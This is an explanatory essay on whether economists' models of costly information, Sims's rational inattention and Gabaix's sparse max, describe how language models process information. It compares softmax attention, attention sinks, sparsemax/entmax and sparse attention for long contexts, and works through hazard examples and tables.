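# Do economic models of costly information describe AI systems with limited processing?

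## What do models of costly information say, and what would it take for them to describe an AI system?

Rational inattention is an economic theory in which a decision-maker chooses how much to learn by weighing better decisions against the cost of information. In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Christopher Sims (2003) let actions depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity, which, like a telephone line, can carry information only at a limited rate. He showed that this limit can play much the same role as an adjustment cost, a standard explanation for prices that move slowly. On this view, a shopper who overlooks a sales tax need not be careless, because the effort of finding out may exceed the expected gain. The economist Xavier Gabaix developed a related theory, sparsity, which reaches similar conclusions more simply by having the decision-maker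 ignore every variable whose effect on the decision is too small to be worth attention.

Trained AI systems also act on less information than is available to them. A language model can take in only so much text at once, has a limited amount of computation for each task, and sometimes answers as though a sentence in its input were missing. Whether the economists' models describe these systems depends on what the models imply and on what we count as a fit.

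### The price of information and the choice rule

The decision-maker starts with a prior belief about an unknown state of the world, ω, and must pick an action a, which pays u(a,ω). Before acting it may learn about ω in whatever form it likes: roughly or precisely, about one aspect only, or not at all. It maximises

E[u(a,ω)] − λ · I(a;ω)

The second term is the information cost. I(a;ω) is the mutual information between action and state, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and λ is the cost per unit. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certainty and largest when all possibilities are equally likely. The decision-maker learns about the state before acting, but the cost can be calculated from the action because learning something that doesn't change the action would add cost without benefit. At the optimum, each action therefore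 goes with a single belief about the state, so the mutual information between action and state equals that between belief and state.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, defend this cost by treating learning as asking yes-or-no questions. If every question costs the same and the decision-maker asks the best ones, the total cost is proportional to mutual information. They also replace Sims's ceiling on information with a cost per unit, which lets a decision-maker learn more in total when more is at stake, whereas under a ceiling it can only move its learning from one matter to another.

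Their main result gives the probability of each action in each state:

P(a|ω) = P(a) · exp(u(a,ω)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) · exp(u(b,ω)/λ)

Without the P(a) terms, this is a softmax (economists call it the multinomial logit), which exponentiates scores and normalises them into positive shares that sum to one. P(a) is the overall frequency of action a, averaged across states. The decision-maker chooses these frequencies together with what to learn, so they are part of the solution and not fixed beforehand. Both choices depend on the prior and on λ. Some actions end up with a frequency of zero and are never taken.

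An old puzzle about buses shows the difference this makes. Suppose a traveller takes the bus half the time and the train the other half, and the company adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. A plain softmax counts the second bus as a separate option, which cuts the train's share to a third. Under Matějka and McKay's rule, the train keeps its half because the traveller gains nothing by telling the buses apart.

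### A hazard not worth checking for

Take a decision-maker who can proceed or stop. A hazard is present with probability 0.1. Proceeding pays 1 if the way is safe and −L if it is hazardous, stopping pays 0, and λ is 1. Write p for the overall probability of proceeding. Substituting the choice rule back into the objective leaves one unknown, and the best p maximises

0.9 · ln(1 + p(e − 1)) + 0.1 · ln(1 − p(1 − e^−L))

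This expression is still rising at p = 1 if e^L is below 1 + 9(1 − 1/e), or about 6.69, which means L is below about 1.90. In that range the decision-maker always proceeds without checking, even though it could check and one case in ten is hazardous. When L is above about 1.90, it starts to check.

| Loss L | Proceeds when hazardous | Proceeds when safe | Information bought, as a share of what certainty would take |
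|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 99.4% | 5% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 95.6% | 39% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 93.8% | 62% |

At L = 3, the decision-maker's best plan is to proceed in more than a quarter of hazardous cases. This plan earns 0.65 after subtracting the information cost, slightly more than the 0.60 from always proceeding without information. A plain softmax on the same payoffs would proceed in 4.7% of hazardous cases and 73% of safe ones. The whole difference between the plan and the softmax comes from P(a), which is 0.89 for proceeding.

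### Dropping minor variables

*Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2018) represents attention to a variable x as a number m between 0 and 1. The decision-maker acts as if x had the value m·x + (1 − m)·x_d, where x_d is the default, the value that comes to mind without thought. The default is usually the average, but it can be cruder, as when a shopper assumes a price of $10 for goods that average $10.85.

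The sparse max chooses m by setting the loss from misperceiving x against a price κ for attending to it. In its simplest form it minimises ½(1 − m)²Λ + κm, and the answer is

m = max(0, 1 − κ/Λ)

Λ measures how much the variable matters. It is the product of the variance of x, the square of x's effect on the best action, and the curvature of the payoff, which determines how fast losses grow as the action moves away from the best one. With κ = 1, a variable with Λ = 4 gets attention of 0.75, one with Λ = 1.2 gets about 0.17, and one with Λ = 0.5 gets none. Someone choosing a wine for dinner, for example, thinks about price and quality but not interest rates.

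Rational inattention and the sparse max can dampen a decision-maker's response by the same amount. In *Rational Inattention*, a survey of the field, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) analyze a manager setting a price when losses are quadratic and uncertainty follows a bell curve. The manager's responsiveness to market conditions is max(0, 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²)), where r scales the stakes, a is the effect of conditions on the best price and σ² is their variance. Setting Λ = 2ra²σ² and κ = λ gives exactly the sparse max formula. However, the rationally inattentive manager also makes random mistakes around the dampened response, which the sparse max leaves out.

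### Five predictions

Between them the models yield five predictions that one could take to a machine.

1. Higher stakes bring more information use. In the hazard problem, raising L from 2 to 5 cuts the share of hazards missed from 88% to 4%, while the share of safe cases wrongly stopped rises only to 6%.
2. A higher price of information brings less of it. Doubling λ moves the point at which checking begins from L ≈ 1.90 to L ≈ 3.03, so a decision-maker that used to catch 71% of hazards at L = 3 now catches none.
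3. Facts that rarely vary are the first to suffer neglect. If the hazard turns up in one case in a hundred instead of one in ten, checking begins only at L ≈ 4.15.
4. Errors lean towards the default. At L = 3 the decision-maker wrongly proceeds in 28.5% of hazardous cases and wrongly stops in 4.4% of safe ones, even though the first mistake costs three times as much.
5. Under the Shannon cost, order and layout do not matter.

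The Shannon cost also implies, strangely, that a decision-maker makes mistakes equally often in any two situations with the same payoffs, even if one is harder to judge. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) illustrates this with a screen of 100 balls, of which 40, 49, 51 or 60 are red. The decision-maker can accept a bet that wins if most are blue and loses if most are red. Under the Shannon cost, mistakes are as likely with 40 red balls as with 49, although most people would expect more with 49. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a decision-maker who behaved differently would have processed information to make a distinction it could not use. By the same reasoning, it is exactly as likely to notice a warning on page 90 of a document as one on page 1, provided the warning's position doesn't affect the payoffs.

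Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, notes that people may believe the top item on a list is more likely to be the best, in which case it makes sense for them to favour it. An experimenter can shuffle the list so that position gives no information about quality. A language model may still favour the top item out of a habit learned from its training texts, which makes an order effect harder to interpret.

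Prediction 3 also needs a qualification that matters for AI. In the hazard problem with Shannon costs, the loss L needed to make checking worthwhile grows only with the logarithm of the hazard's rarity. For a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the decision-maker begins checking at L ≈ 8.75, because near-certainty leaves little entropy to remove and the cost of information is therefore low. If a full check instead costs a flat 0.19, whatever it is likely to find, checking still begins at L = 1.9 when the hazard has probability 0.1, but at L = 1,900 when the probability is one in 10,000. Reading a long file in case it contains a warning looks much more like the flat-cost case. Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrate the general point with a prospector who can find out whether there is oil underground only by drilling, and can't reduce the cost of the well by choosing a different question.

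A system could also satisfy some of these predictions without choosing its information at all. Gabaix derives the weighted average of truth and default from plain noise. A decision-maker who receives a blurred signal of fixed quality, and interprets it correctly, puts weight σ_x²/(σ_x² + σ_ε²) on the signal, where σ_x² is the variance of the fact and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise. It then errs towards the default and responds less to facts that vary less, even though information isn't costly. Neglect of steady facts and errors towards the default (3 and 4) are therefore weak evidence for costly information, unless the system completely ignores facts that vary less than some threshold.

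Responses to stakes and prices (1 and 2) discriminate better, if the test separates better information from greater caution. With fixed noise, raising L makes the decision-maker stop more often in both safe and hazardous cases, but leaves it no better informed. To show prediction 1, a language model told that the stakes are high must therefore get better at telling hazardous cases from safe ones, not just become more cautious.

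### What people do

Experiments on people give the theory qualified support. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) showed subjects screens of red and blue balls, told them how likely each mixture was, and paid them according to the mixture and the action they chose. Subjects had no time limit and paid no fee for looking, so anyone willing to count the balls could have been right every time. Subjects generally made mistakes, which suggests an internal cost.

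In one experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct choice. The behaviour of 81% of subjects did not depart significantly from what *some* information cost would produce. The Shannon cost did worse, as subjects typically responded to incentives less strongly than it predicts. In another experiment, adding an option to the menu made an old option more popular. This cannot happen if attention is fixed, but rational inattention allows it, because the new option can give people a reason to look, and they may then find that the old one is good.

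Prediction 5 did poorly in the ball task, where subjects found similar mixtures hard to tell apart. It became a reasonable approximation when Dean and Neligh replaced the balls with a letter-recognition task. The Shannon form therefore describes people better when no two states look more alike than any other two.

Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, shows how rigid that form is. Each extra unit of payoff difference between two actions multiplies the odds that link the state to the chosen action by the same factor, whether the difference started at one dollar or a million. Few would expect people to behave this way, and there is no obvious reason to expect a neural network to.

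Evidence from markets also suggests that attention rises with the stakes. Gabaix collects eleven estimates of the attention parameter m, with a mean of 0.44. Buyers on eBay gave shipping costs no weight when the costs were 3% of an iPod's price, but a weight of 0.82 when they were 38% of a CD's price. These cases involve different goods and buyers, and Gabaix warns that the pattern would be less clear if the tasks had varied more in complexity. More convincing evidence comes from a comparison within one laboratory study, in which attention to a sales tax rose from 0.25 to 0.48 when the experimenters tripled the tax.

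### What a language model has to work with

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, which turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from its own token and the earlier ones. The attention weight is each token's share of that average, and the layer computes these shares with a softmax. A further step then transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, another softmax assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. So far, the only connection between attention weights and what economists call attention is the name.

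The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Early systems could take in a few thousand tokens, and some recent ones can take in a million or more. Text outside the window has no effect on the answer, and text inside it may have none either, even though it is available to every layer.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, typically billions of numbers, to improve its predictions of text or to raise a reward. During inference, when the network processes a user's input, the parameters usually stay fixed. The system can still have an inference budget, which is the computation, reasoning tokens or tool calls available for a task. An agent that can open files or search the web may use that budget to read more, or may stop and answer.

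The economists' decision-maker does in a single step what an AI system divides between training and inference. The theory's choice of what to learn could correspond to training, which shapes what the network responds to over a vast number of cases, or to an agent's decision at inference about whether to open one more file. Maćkowiak and colleagues allow for both. They treat rational inattention as an "as-if" model, suited to repeated choices, and allow that the decision-maker may have learned its strategy gradually through experience. They expect the model to fit less well when decisions are new, quick and one-off, and a trained network faces both kinds of decision.

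### Three senses of "describe"

The claim that an economic model describes an AI system can mean that the two share a formula, that they behave alike, or that they work by the same process. People easily confuse these meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

A shared formula is the easiest similarity to find, but it is the weakest evidence that a model of costly information describes an AI system. Transformers use softmax in two places, and it also appears in Matějka and McKay's rule. But Matějka and McKay point out that the same expression follows from random noise in how a chooser values the options, if the noise has a particular distribution, and from an axiom about ratios of choice probabilities that mentions neither noise nor information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a single given prior, rational inattention can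 reproduce the choice probabilities of any model in a broad class where people know what they are choosing and their tastes vary at random, as long as the information cost takes a suitable form. Matching one set of choice frequencies, however closely, therefore cannot show which explanation is true.

Shared behaviour means that the predictions hold when somebody varies the stakes, the price of information, the frequency of a fact or its place on the page. Here the difficulty is to pin the model down beforehand. Only the ratio of payoff to λ affects choices, so doubling every payoff looks exactly like halving the price, and a researcher who infers λ from the same mistakes it is supposed to explain has explained very little. With the cost left open, the problem gets worse: Dean and Neligh call the cost function in their general model essentially a high-dimensional free parameter. (Formal tests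 can still rule out every cost at once, given the right data.)

In a laboratory experiment with people, the experimenter sets the payoffs in dollars and announces the prior, but for a language model it is debatable what either one is. The payoff might be the reward used in training or the goal stated in the prompt. The prior might be the frequencies in the training data or those in the task at hand. Telling the model that a mistake would cost a million dollars raises the stakes only if the system responds to such instructions.

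For these models to describe an AI system's process, the system would have to incur some cost of information and trade it against better decisions. Economists rarely claim this even of people, whose mental effort nobody can measure directly. The question is easier to answer for AI systems, because engineers can count tokens and tool calls and read the training objective. An agent that loses reward for each search, and learns to search only when the answer is worth the penalty, comes close to the decision-maker in the models. A network that performs the same computation on every token, whatever is at stake, makes no such trade-off at inference. It could still pass every behavioural test if training had already built the trade-off into its behaviour.

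## Is attention inside a language model the same as rational inattention?

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) write that self-attention, the weighted averaging in a transformer layer, "is a special type of rational inattention mechanism". They argue by analogy that both allocate processing efficiently, since people save mental effort by favouring some information and ignoring the rest, and a transformer gives more weight to the relevant parts of its input. The test they build on this idea uses only a model's answers, not its attention weights.

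Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, state the claim formally. They observe that the choice rule from rational inattention has the same form as the softmax that produces attention weights, and they show that the weights solve an optimisation problem of the rational-inattention type. The mathematics is right, but this problem differs from the economists' problem in ways that change the answer.

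### Softmax as the answer to an optimisation problem

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights. For the position it is updating, a head computes a list of numbers called the query. For that position and every earlier one it computes two more lists, a key and a value. The score s_j of token j is the dot product of the query with that token's key: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The attention weights are then

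α_j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, Σ_j α_j v_j.

Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, derives the same weights from an optimisation. Let the shares p_j sum to one, and choose them to maximise

Σ_j p_j s_j + τ H(p), where H(p) = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

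The first term is the average score, which is highest when the top-scoring token gets all the weight. The second is τ times the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. To find the best compromise, attach a multiplier μ to the condition that the shares sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each p_j to zero:

s_j − τ(log p_j + 1) − μ = 0

This rearranges to log p_j = s_j/τ − 1 − μ/τ. Only s_j/τ differs from token to token, so p_j is proportional to exp(s_j/τ), and dividing by the total gives the softmax. Entropy is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique.

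Suppose three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, and τ is 1. Softmax gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. The weighted average score is 1.58 and the entropy is 0.83, for a total of 2.41. Putting all the weight on the first token would give a total of 2, and equal weights would give 2.10.

This derivation did not come from economics. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) already derived softmax attention from an entropy term, *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) connected self-attention to a maximum-entropy problem, and Litman traces the underlying principle to statistical mechanics. The derivation holds for every softmax, whatever the scores represent. A network computes its attention weights by evaluating the formula once, without comparing alternatives to find the best ones.

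### A bonus in place of a charge

The entropy term enters the objective with a plus sign, so it rewards spreading the weight and does not depend on how much the head has learned. Nguyen and Zhu nevertheless call it an information cost, and describe attention as fully rational when τ = 0 and that cost disappears.

The economists' objective contains a similar bonus, which explains the resemblance. The mutual information between action and state equals the overall entropy of the action minus its average entropy within each state. Subtracting λ times the mutual information from the payoff therefore gives

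E[u(a,ω)] + λ · (average entropy of a within each state) − λ · (overall entropy of a)

The first two terms are the attention problem, solved separately for each state. They favour randomness because someone who acts at random in a given state needs to know little about it. The last term, which attention lacks, penalises variety in behaviour overall, so always doing the same thing incurs no penalty.

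The hazard example shows how much depends on that term. When the loss L is 1, the rationally inattentive decision-maker always proceeds without checking. A plain softmax on the same payoffs proceeds in 27% of hazardous cases and 73% of safe ones. Each plan is the best one for its own objective:

| Plan at L = 1 | Average payoff | Payoff minus information cost | Payoff plus entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
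| Always proceed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Plain softmax | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.21 |

The softmax plan stops in more than a quarter of safe cases because the bonus rewards it for mixing, even though stopping there gains nothing. It also uses information that the other plan doesn't, since treating safe and hazardous cases differently requires telling them apart.

To apply the plain softmax to these payoffs, one must already know whether the way is safe, which the economists' decision-maker could learn only by acquiring costly information. An attention head has no such unknown, because it computes a score for every token before computing any weights. Even a token whose weight ends up near zero has been scored in the same way as the rest.

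### Fixed and chosen reference distributions

The comparison becomes clearer if one thinks of entropy as distance from a reference distribution. KL divergence, Σ_j p_j log(p_j/π_j), measures how far the shares p depart from a reference π. As Litman and Guo (2026) show in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, rewarding entropy amounts to penalising KL divergence from equal shares. With a different reference in the penalty, the best weights become

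p_j = π_j · exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k π_k · exp(s_k/τ)

This has the same shape as Matějka and McKay's rule, with π_j in the place of P(a), the overall frequency of an action.

Their decision-maker also faces a KL penalty, which measures how far its behaviour in each state departs from P(a). P(a) is the average of that behaviour across states, and this choice of reference minimises the total penalty. The decision-maker therefore chooses the reference and the actions together, whereas in standard attention the reference is uniform for every input and task.

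The two rules agree when the chosen frequencies are equal, for example when two states are equally likely, each has its own correct action, and the payoffs are symmetric. In the hazard problem, safe cases are nine times as common as hazardous ones, and at L = 1 the chosen frequencies are 100% and 0%.

Litman and Guo then built a transformer that learns its reference distribution π over positions. They trained a model with 1.23 billion parameters on stretches of 2,048 tokens and compared it with an otherwise identical model that used a common way of encoding position. At the training length, the two had almost the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 20.75 and 20.82. At eight times that length, the new model's perplexity was 24.8 and the other's was 417. So the reference distribution matters a good deal in practice, but learning it doesn't turn attention into rational inattention,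 because training adjusts π to improve predictions and nothing requires π to match the average of the weights the head uses.

Defenders of the equivalence have a better reply, which is that the missing term can hide in the scores. If every query scores some token higher by τ log π_j, standard attention gives the same weights as it would with reference π. Litman and Guo think that ordinary transformers do something like this, by learning keys that score highly whatever the query. The absence of P(a) from the formula therefore doesn't prove that nothing like it affects the weights. Some differences would remain even so. A rationally inattentive decision-maker can drop an action entirely, whereas softmax gives every token some weight as long as its score is finite, as *Entropy-Generated Attention Beyond Softmax and Entmax* (2026) points out. (Other penalties, such as the one behind sparsemax,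 do produce exact zeros.)

### Larger scores and higher stakes

If scores were payoffs and τ were the price of information, multiplying all the scores by the same number would be like raising the stakes. Tripling the scores in the three-token example changes the weights from 67%, 24% and 9% to 95%, 5% and 0.2%.

Gabaix's sparse max responds in the opposite way. Tripling every payoff triples each variable's importance Λ, so the three variables that earlier received attention of 0.75, 0.17 and 0 now receive 0.92, 0.72 and 0.33. Attention can rise for all three because it has no fixed total, whereas a language model's attention weights must sum to one. Even in Sims's original model, where capacity is capped, multiplying all payoffs by the same number would leave the best use of that capacity unchanged.

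Rational inattention with a price per unit of information gives the same kind of result as the sparse max. In the hazard problem at L = 1, tripling both the gain and the loss makes the decision-maker start checking. It then catches 55% of hazards and still proceeds in 99.7% of safe cases. An attention head, by contrast, gets no new information from larger scores, because the keys and values available to it don't change.

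τ also doesn't work like a price. The original transformer sets it to the square root of the length of the key lists, and Litman explains the statistical reason. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the variance of their dot product equals the length of the lists. Dividing by the square root of that length keeps the spread of the scores the same at any length and prevents softmax from putting almost all the weight on one token. For keys of 128 numbers, τ is about 11.3, regardless of how much accuracy matters for the text.

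Designers can let the temperature vary to control how concentrated the weights are. In *Kuramoto Attention* (2026), the model learns how strongly to scale its scores. A large scale concentrates the weights on the closest matches, and a scale near zero makes them nearly equal. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) adjusts the temperature based on the entropy of the weights, sharpening them when they are too diffuse and leaving them unchanged when they are already concentrated. Neither method accounts for how serious a mistake would be.

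### Blending inside the network, choosing at the output

A decision-maker with a 27% choice probability takes the action in 27 cases out of 100, whereas an attention head that gives a token a weight of 27% adds 27% of that token's value vector to its output every time it processes the same text, with no random draw. The layer then combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the list of numbers already at that position. If one token supports proceeding and another supports stopping, later layers receive a mixture of the two vectors, and we can't tell from the weights alone which action the system will take.

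The softmax at the end of the network is a better comparison to economic choice, because the system can draw the next token at random from its probabilities. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives this softmax from the same kind of objective, average score plus an entropy bonus weighted by the sampling temperature. Nguyen and Zhu also write the output rule in this form, again without P(a).

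The sampling temperature is separate from the τ in the attention heads, and a user or developer can usually change it after training. If three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 67% at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 51% at temperature 2. The network has processed the preceding text in the same way in each case, and the ranking of the candidates doesn't change. (Once the system has drawn a different token, of course, it continues from a different text.)

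Raising the price of information, λ, has a different effect from raising the temperature of a softmax. In the hazard problem at L = 3, doubling the temperature of a plain softmax makes it proceed in 18% of hazardous cases, up from 5%, and in 62% of safe cases, down from 73%, so both figures move towards 50%. Doubling λ makes the rationally inattentive decision-maker proceed every time. At very high temperatures, the softmax proceeds about half the time whether or not the case is hazardous, while at very high information prices the economists' decision-maker always takes its default action.

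Here too, the scores may contain something like P(a), since training a model to predict text should raise the scores of common words. At temperature 1, this could create a default much as P(a) does. But the sampling temperature divides the whole score, including any part that reflects how common a word is, whereas λ in Matějka and McKay's rule divides only the payoff. Raising the temperature therefore weakens a default built into the scores, while raising λ makes the decision-maker rely more on its default.

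### Do attention weights show what a model uses?

Even if attention weights don't come from a trade-off between payoff and information cost, they might still show which facts a model uses, which would make them useful for testing economic predictions about neglect. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, and found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's influence, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so substituting new weights for one text at a time is weaker evidence than it seems. They also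 argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation.

A large attention weight in a transformer doesn't necessarily mean that the token contributes much to the head's output. That contribution is the weight multiplied by the token's value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 contributes less than a tenth as much as a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1. After the first layer, a position also holds information that earlier layers have brought in from other tokens, so a high weight on the word "not" in a late layer may bring in information about the rest of the sentence.

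The most striking case is the first token of a text, which is often a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this token received almost 80% of the attention weight in Llama 405B, a large openly available model, on a typical prompt. Engineers call such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large weight but contributes little to the task.

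A common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one. Even when no token is relevant to the position a head is updating, the head must still put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a token with a short value vector has little effect. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues examined one head in Gemma 7B, a smaller model, that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head puts its weight on the first token, which has the shortest value vector, and so leaves the position almost unchanged.

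Some of the best evidence comes from giving heads another way to contribute little. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The gate reduced the first token's average share of the attention weight from 46.7% to 4.8%. Gated models also performed better. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. The improvement may not come from reducing the weight on the first token, because the gate also lets the layer compute functions that it couldn't before. But since gated models perform well without nearly all of this weight, ungated models probably don't rely on it for information about the text.

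*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports an even simpler test on language models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage. Adding a sink token improved these models even when the token was a vector of zeros, with no content.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks are necessary. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep deep networks from blending tokens too much. When they changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the network if they had removed the opening marker. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to a model's design can suppress sinks without making it worse at language modelling. The two findings are compatible if networks need some way to limit blending and sinks are just the way standard softmax provides.

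Some researchers dispute that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that take in images as well as text, cites recent arguments that the sink carries structured, global information that affects the output. A sink further along in the input, such as a patch of background in an image, could carry facts about that particular input, but an opening marker in an ordinary text model can't, because no earlier text feeds into it.

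Litman and Guo's interpretation of sinks comes closest to economics. They prove that when a head's scores barely differ, its weights must fall back to the reference distribution, and they interpret sinks as defaults for such cases. This resembles a decision-maker who falls back on a default after learning nothing. But it reverses the usual meaning of the weights, because a large weight on the first token then means that the head gets almost no information from the text. Someone who treated attention weights as attention in the economist's sense would conclude that Llama 405B puts most of its effort into a marker that is the same in every document. A safer way to find out whether a model has used a fact is to change or delete the fact and see whether the answer changes.

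## Do sparse attention methods drop information for the reasons economists give?

Some attention methods, unlike softmax, can give a token a weight of exactly zero, which removes it from a head's output. Gabaix's decision-maker ignores variables that aren't worth the attention, whereas sparse attention methods drop tokens because irrelevant text makes answers worse or because designers have limited computation. Neither reason depends on how serious a particular mistake would be.

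### Sparsemax and entmax

Scores can be any numbers, but attention weights can't be negative and must sum to one. In *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, Martins and Astudillo (2016) turn scores into weights by choosing the permitted weights closest to the scores. With three tokens, the permitted weights form a triangle in space, and sparsemax finds the point of the triangle nearest to the scores, which is called a projection. One token gets no weight if that point is on an edge between two corners, and a single token gets all the weight if it is at a corner.

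The calculation is short. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold t from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

p_j = max(0, s_j − t)

where t is the number that makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, t is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20.

Expanding the squared distance shows that sparsemax maximises Σ_j p_j s_j − ½ Σ_j p_j². This is again the average score plus a reward for spreading the weight, since the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal. Softmax's entropy reward gives every token some weight, because the reward per unit of added weight grows without limit as a token's weight approaches zero. With squares, that reward is limited, so a token whose score is too low gets no weight.

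Entmax is a family of functions that joins the two:

p_j = max(0, (α − 1)s_j − t)^(1/(α − 1))

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) explains that the formula gives sparsemax at α = 2 and approaches softmax as α approaches 1. At α = 1.5, the same three scores give weights of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. None of these weights is zero, but at this α a token that scores 2 or more below the best one gets a weight of zero.

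### Multiplying everything by ten

Gabaix's sparse max (two words) can give similar-looking numbers. If three variables have importance Λ of 4, 1.5 and 0.8, and the price of attention κ is 1, his formula gives attention of 0.75, 0.33 and 0. The resemblance disappears when the inputs change scale:

| Inputs multiplied by | Sparsemax weights | Attention in Gabaix's sparse max |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.29 | 0, 0, 0 |
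| 1 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.75, 0.33, 0 |
| 10 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88 |

When everything matters ten times as much, Gabaix's decision-maker attends to all three variables, while sparsemax, with its scores multiplied by ten, keeps only one token. Multiplying the scores by 2.5 is enough to do this, because it widens the gap between the top two to 1. When little is at stake, Gabaix's decision-maker ignores every variable, while sparsemax spreads its weight almost equally across the tokens.

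Attention weights must add up to a fixed total, so sparsemax computes its threshold from the scores themselves, and adding 5 to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Gabaix compares the payoff from attending to a variable with a threshold, κ, that doesn't depend on the other variables. If we remove the token that scored 1.0, sparsemax gives the other two weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the token that now gets 0.25 previously had no weight. In Gabaix's model, removing the variable whose Λ was 4 leaves attention to the other two at 0.33 and 0.

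The lasso, a standard statistical method for choosing predictors, is closer to Gabaix's model in this respect. It fits a formula to data while penalising the absolute size of the coefficients. When the predictors are uncorrelated and on a common scale, it moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient toward zero by a fixed penalty and sets any coefficient smaller than the penalty to zero. With a penalty of 0.3, coefficients of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the same result that sparsemax gives. But if the coefficients are ten times as large and the penalty stays the same, the lasso keeps all three, at 9.7, 5.7 and 0.7.

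However, the lasso selects predictors only once. A predictor it drops does not affect any prediction from the resulting formula, even when its value is extreme. Gabaix's decision-maker selects again for each kind of decision, but before seeing the variables' values, because Λ depends on how much a variable usually varies. Sparsemax selects again for every query, after computing every score.

### Dropping tokens to get better answers

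Sparsemax saves little computation because all the scores must be computed before it is applied. Its original purpose was to make attention more selective. Martins and Astudillo tested it in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where it performed about as well as softmax while giving weight to fewer words.

Long texts give a stronger reason to assign some tokens zero weight. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 more than every other token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, softmax gives it 13% of the weight, but in a text of 100,000 it gets only 0.15%, because the tiny weights on all the others add up. Sparsemax gives it all the weight at either length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that if scores stay within fixed bounds, softmax weights spread out without limit as the text grows, whereas entmax with α above 1 can keep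 them on a few tokens.

Entmax drops tokens because the extra ones interfere, so it would drop them even with unlimited computing power. The economists' models don't include this reason for ignoring information, because in them a decision-maker who could learn everything for free would never do worse by learning it.

### Dropping tokens to save computation

Most sparse attention in recent large models has a different purpose. As a model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In ordinary ("dense") attention, each new token must be compared with all of them, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. The main ways to reduce this work differ in what they score and in who fixes the number of tokens kept:

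| Method | What it scores | What fixes the number kept | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k with a learned indexer | Every earlier token or compressed entry | The designers | Less computation |
| Top-k blocks | A summary of each block of tokens | The designers | Less computation |
| Entmax blocks | A summary of each block of tokens | The scores, around an average the designers choose | Less computation and better focus |
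| Eviction | Each stored token, often by the weight it has received so far | A memory limit | Less memory |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on its model of that name, describes a learned indexer, a small network that scores every earlier token against each new one. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128K-token text. This limit stays the same regardless of how much is at stake in the task.

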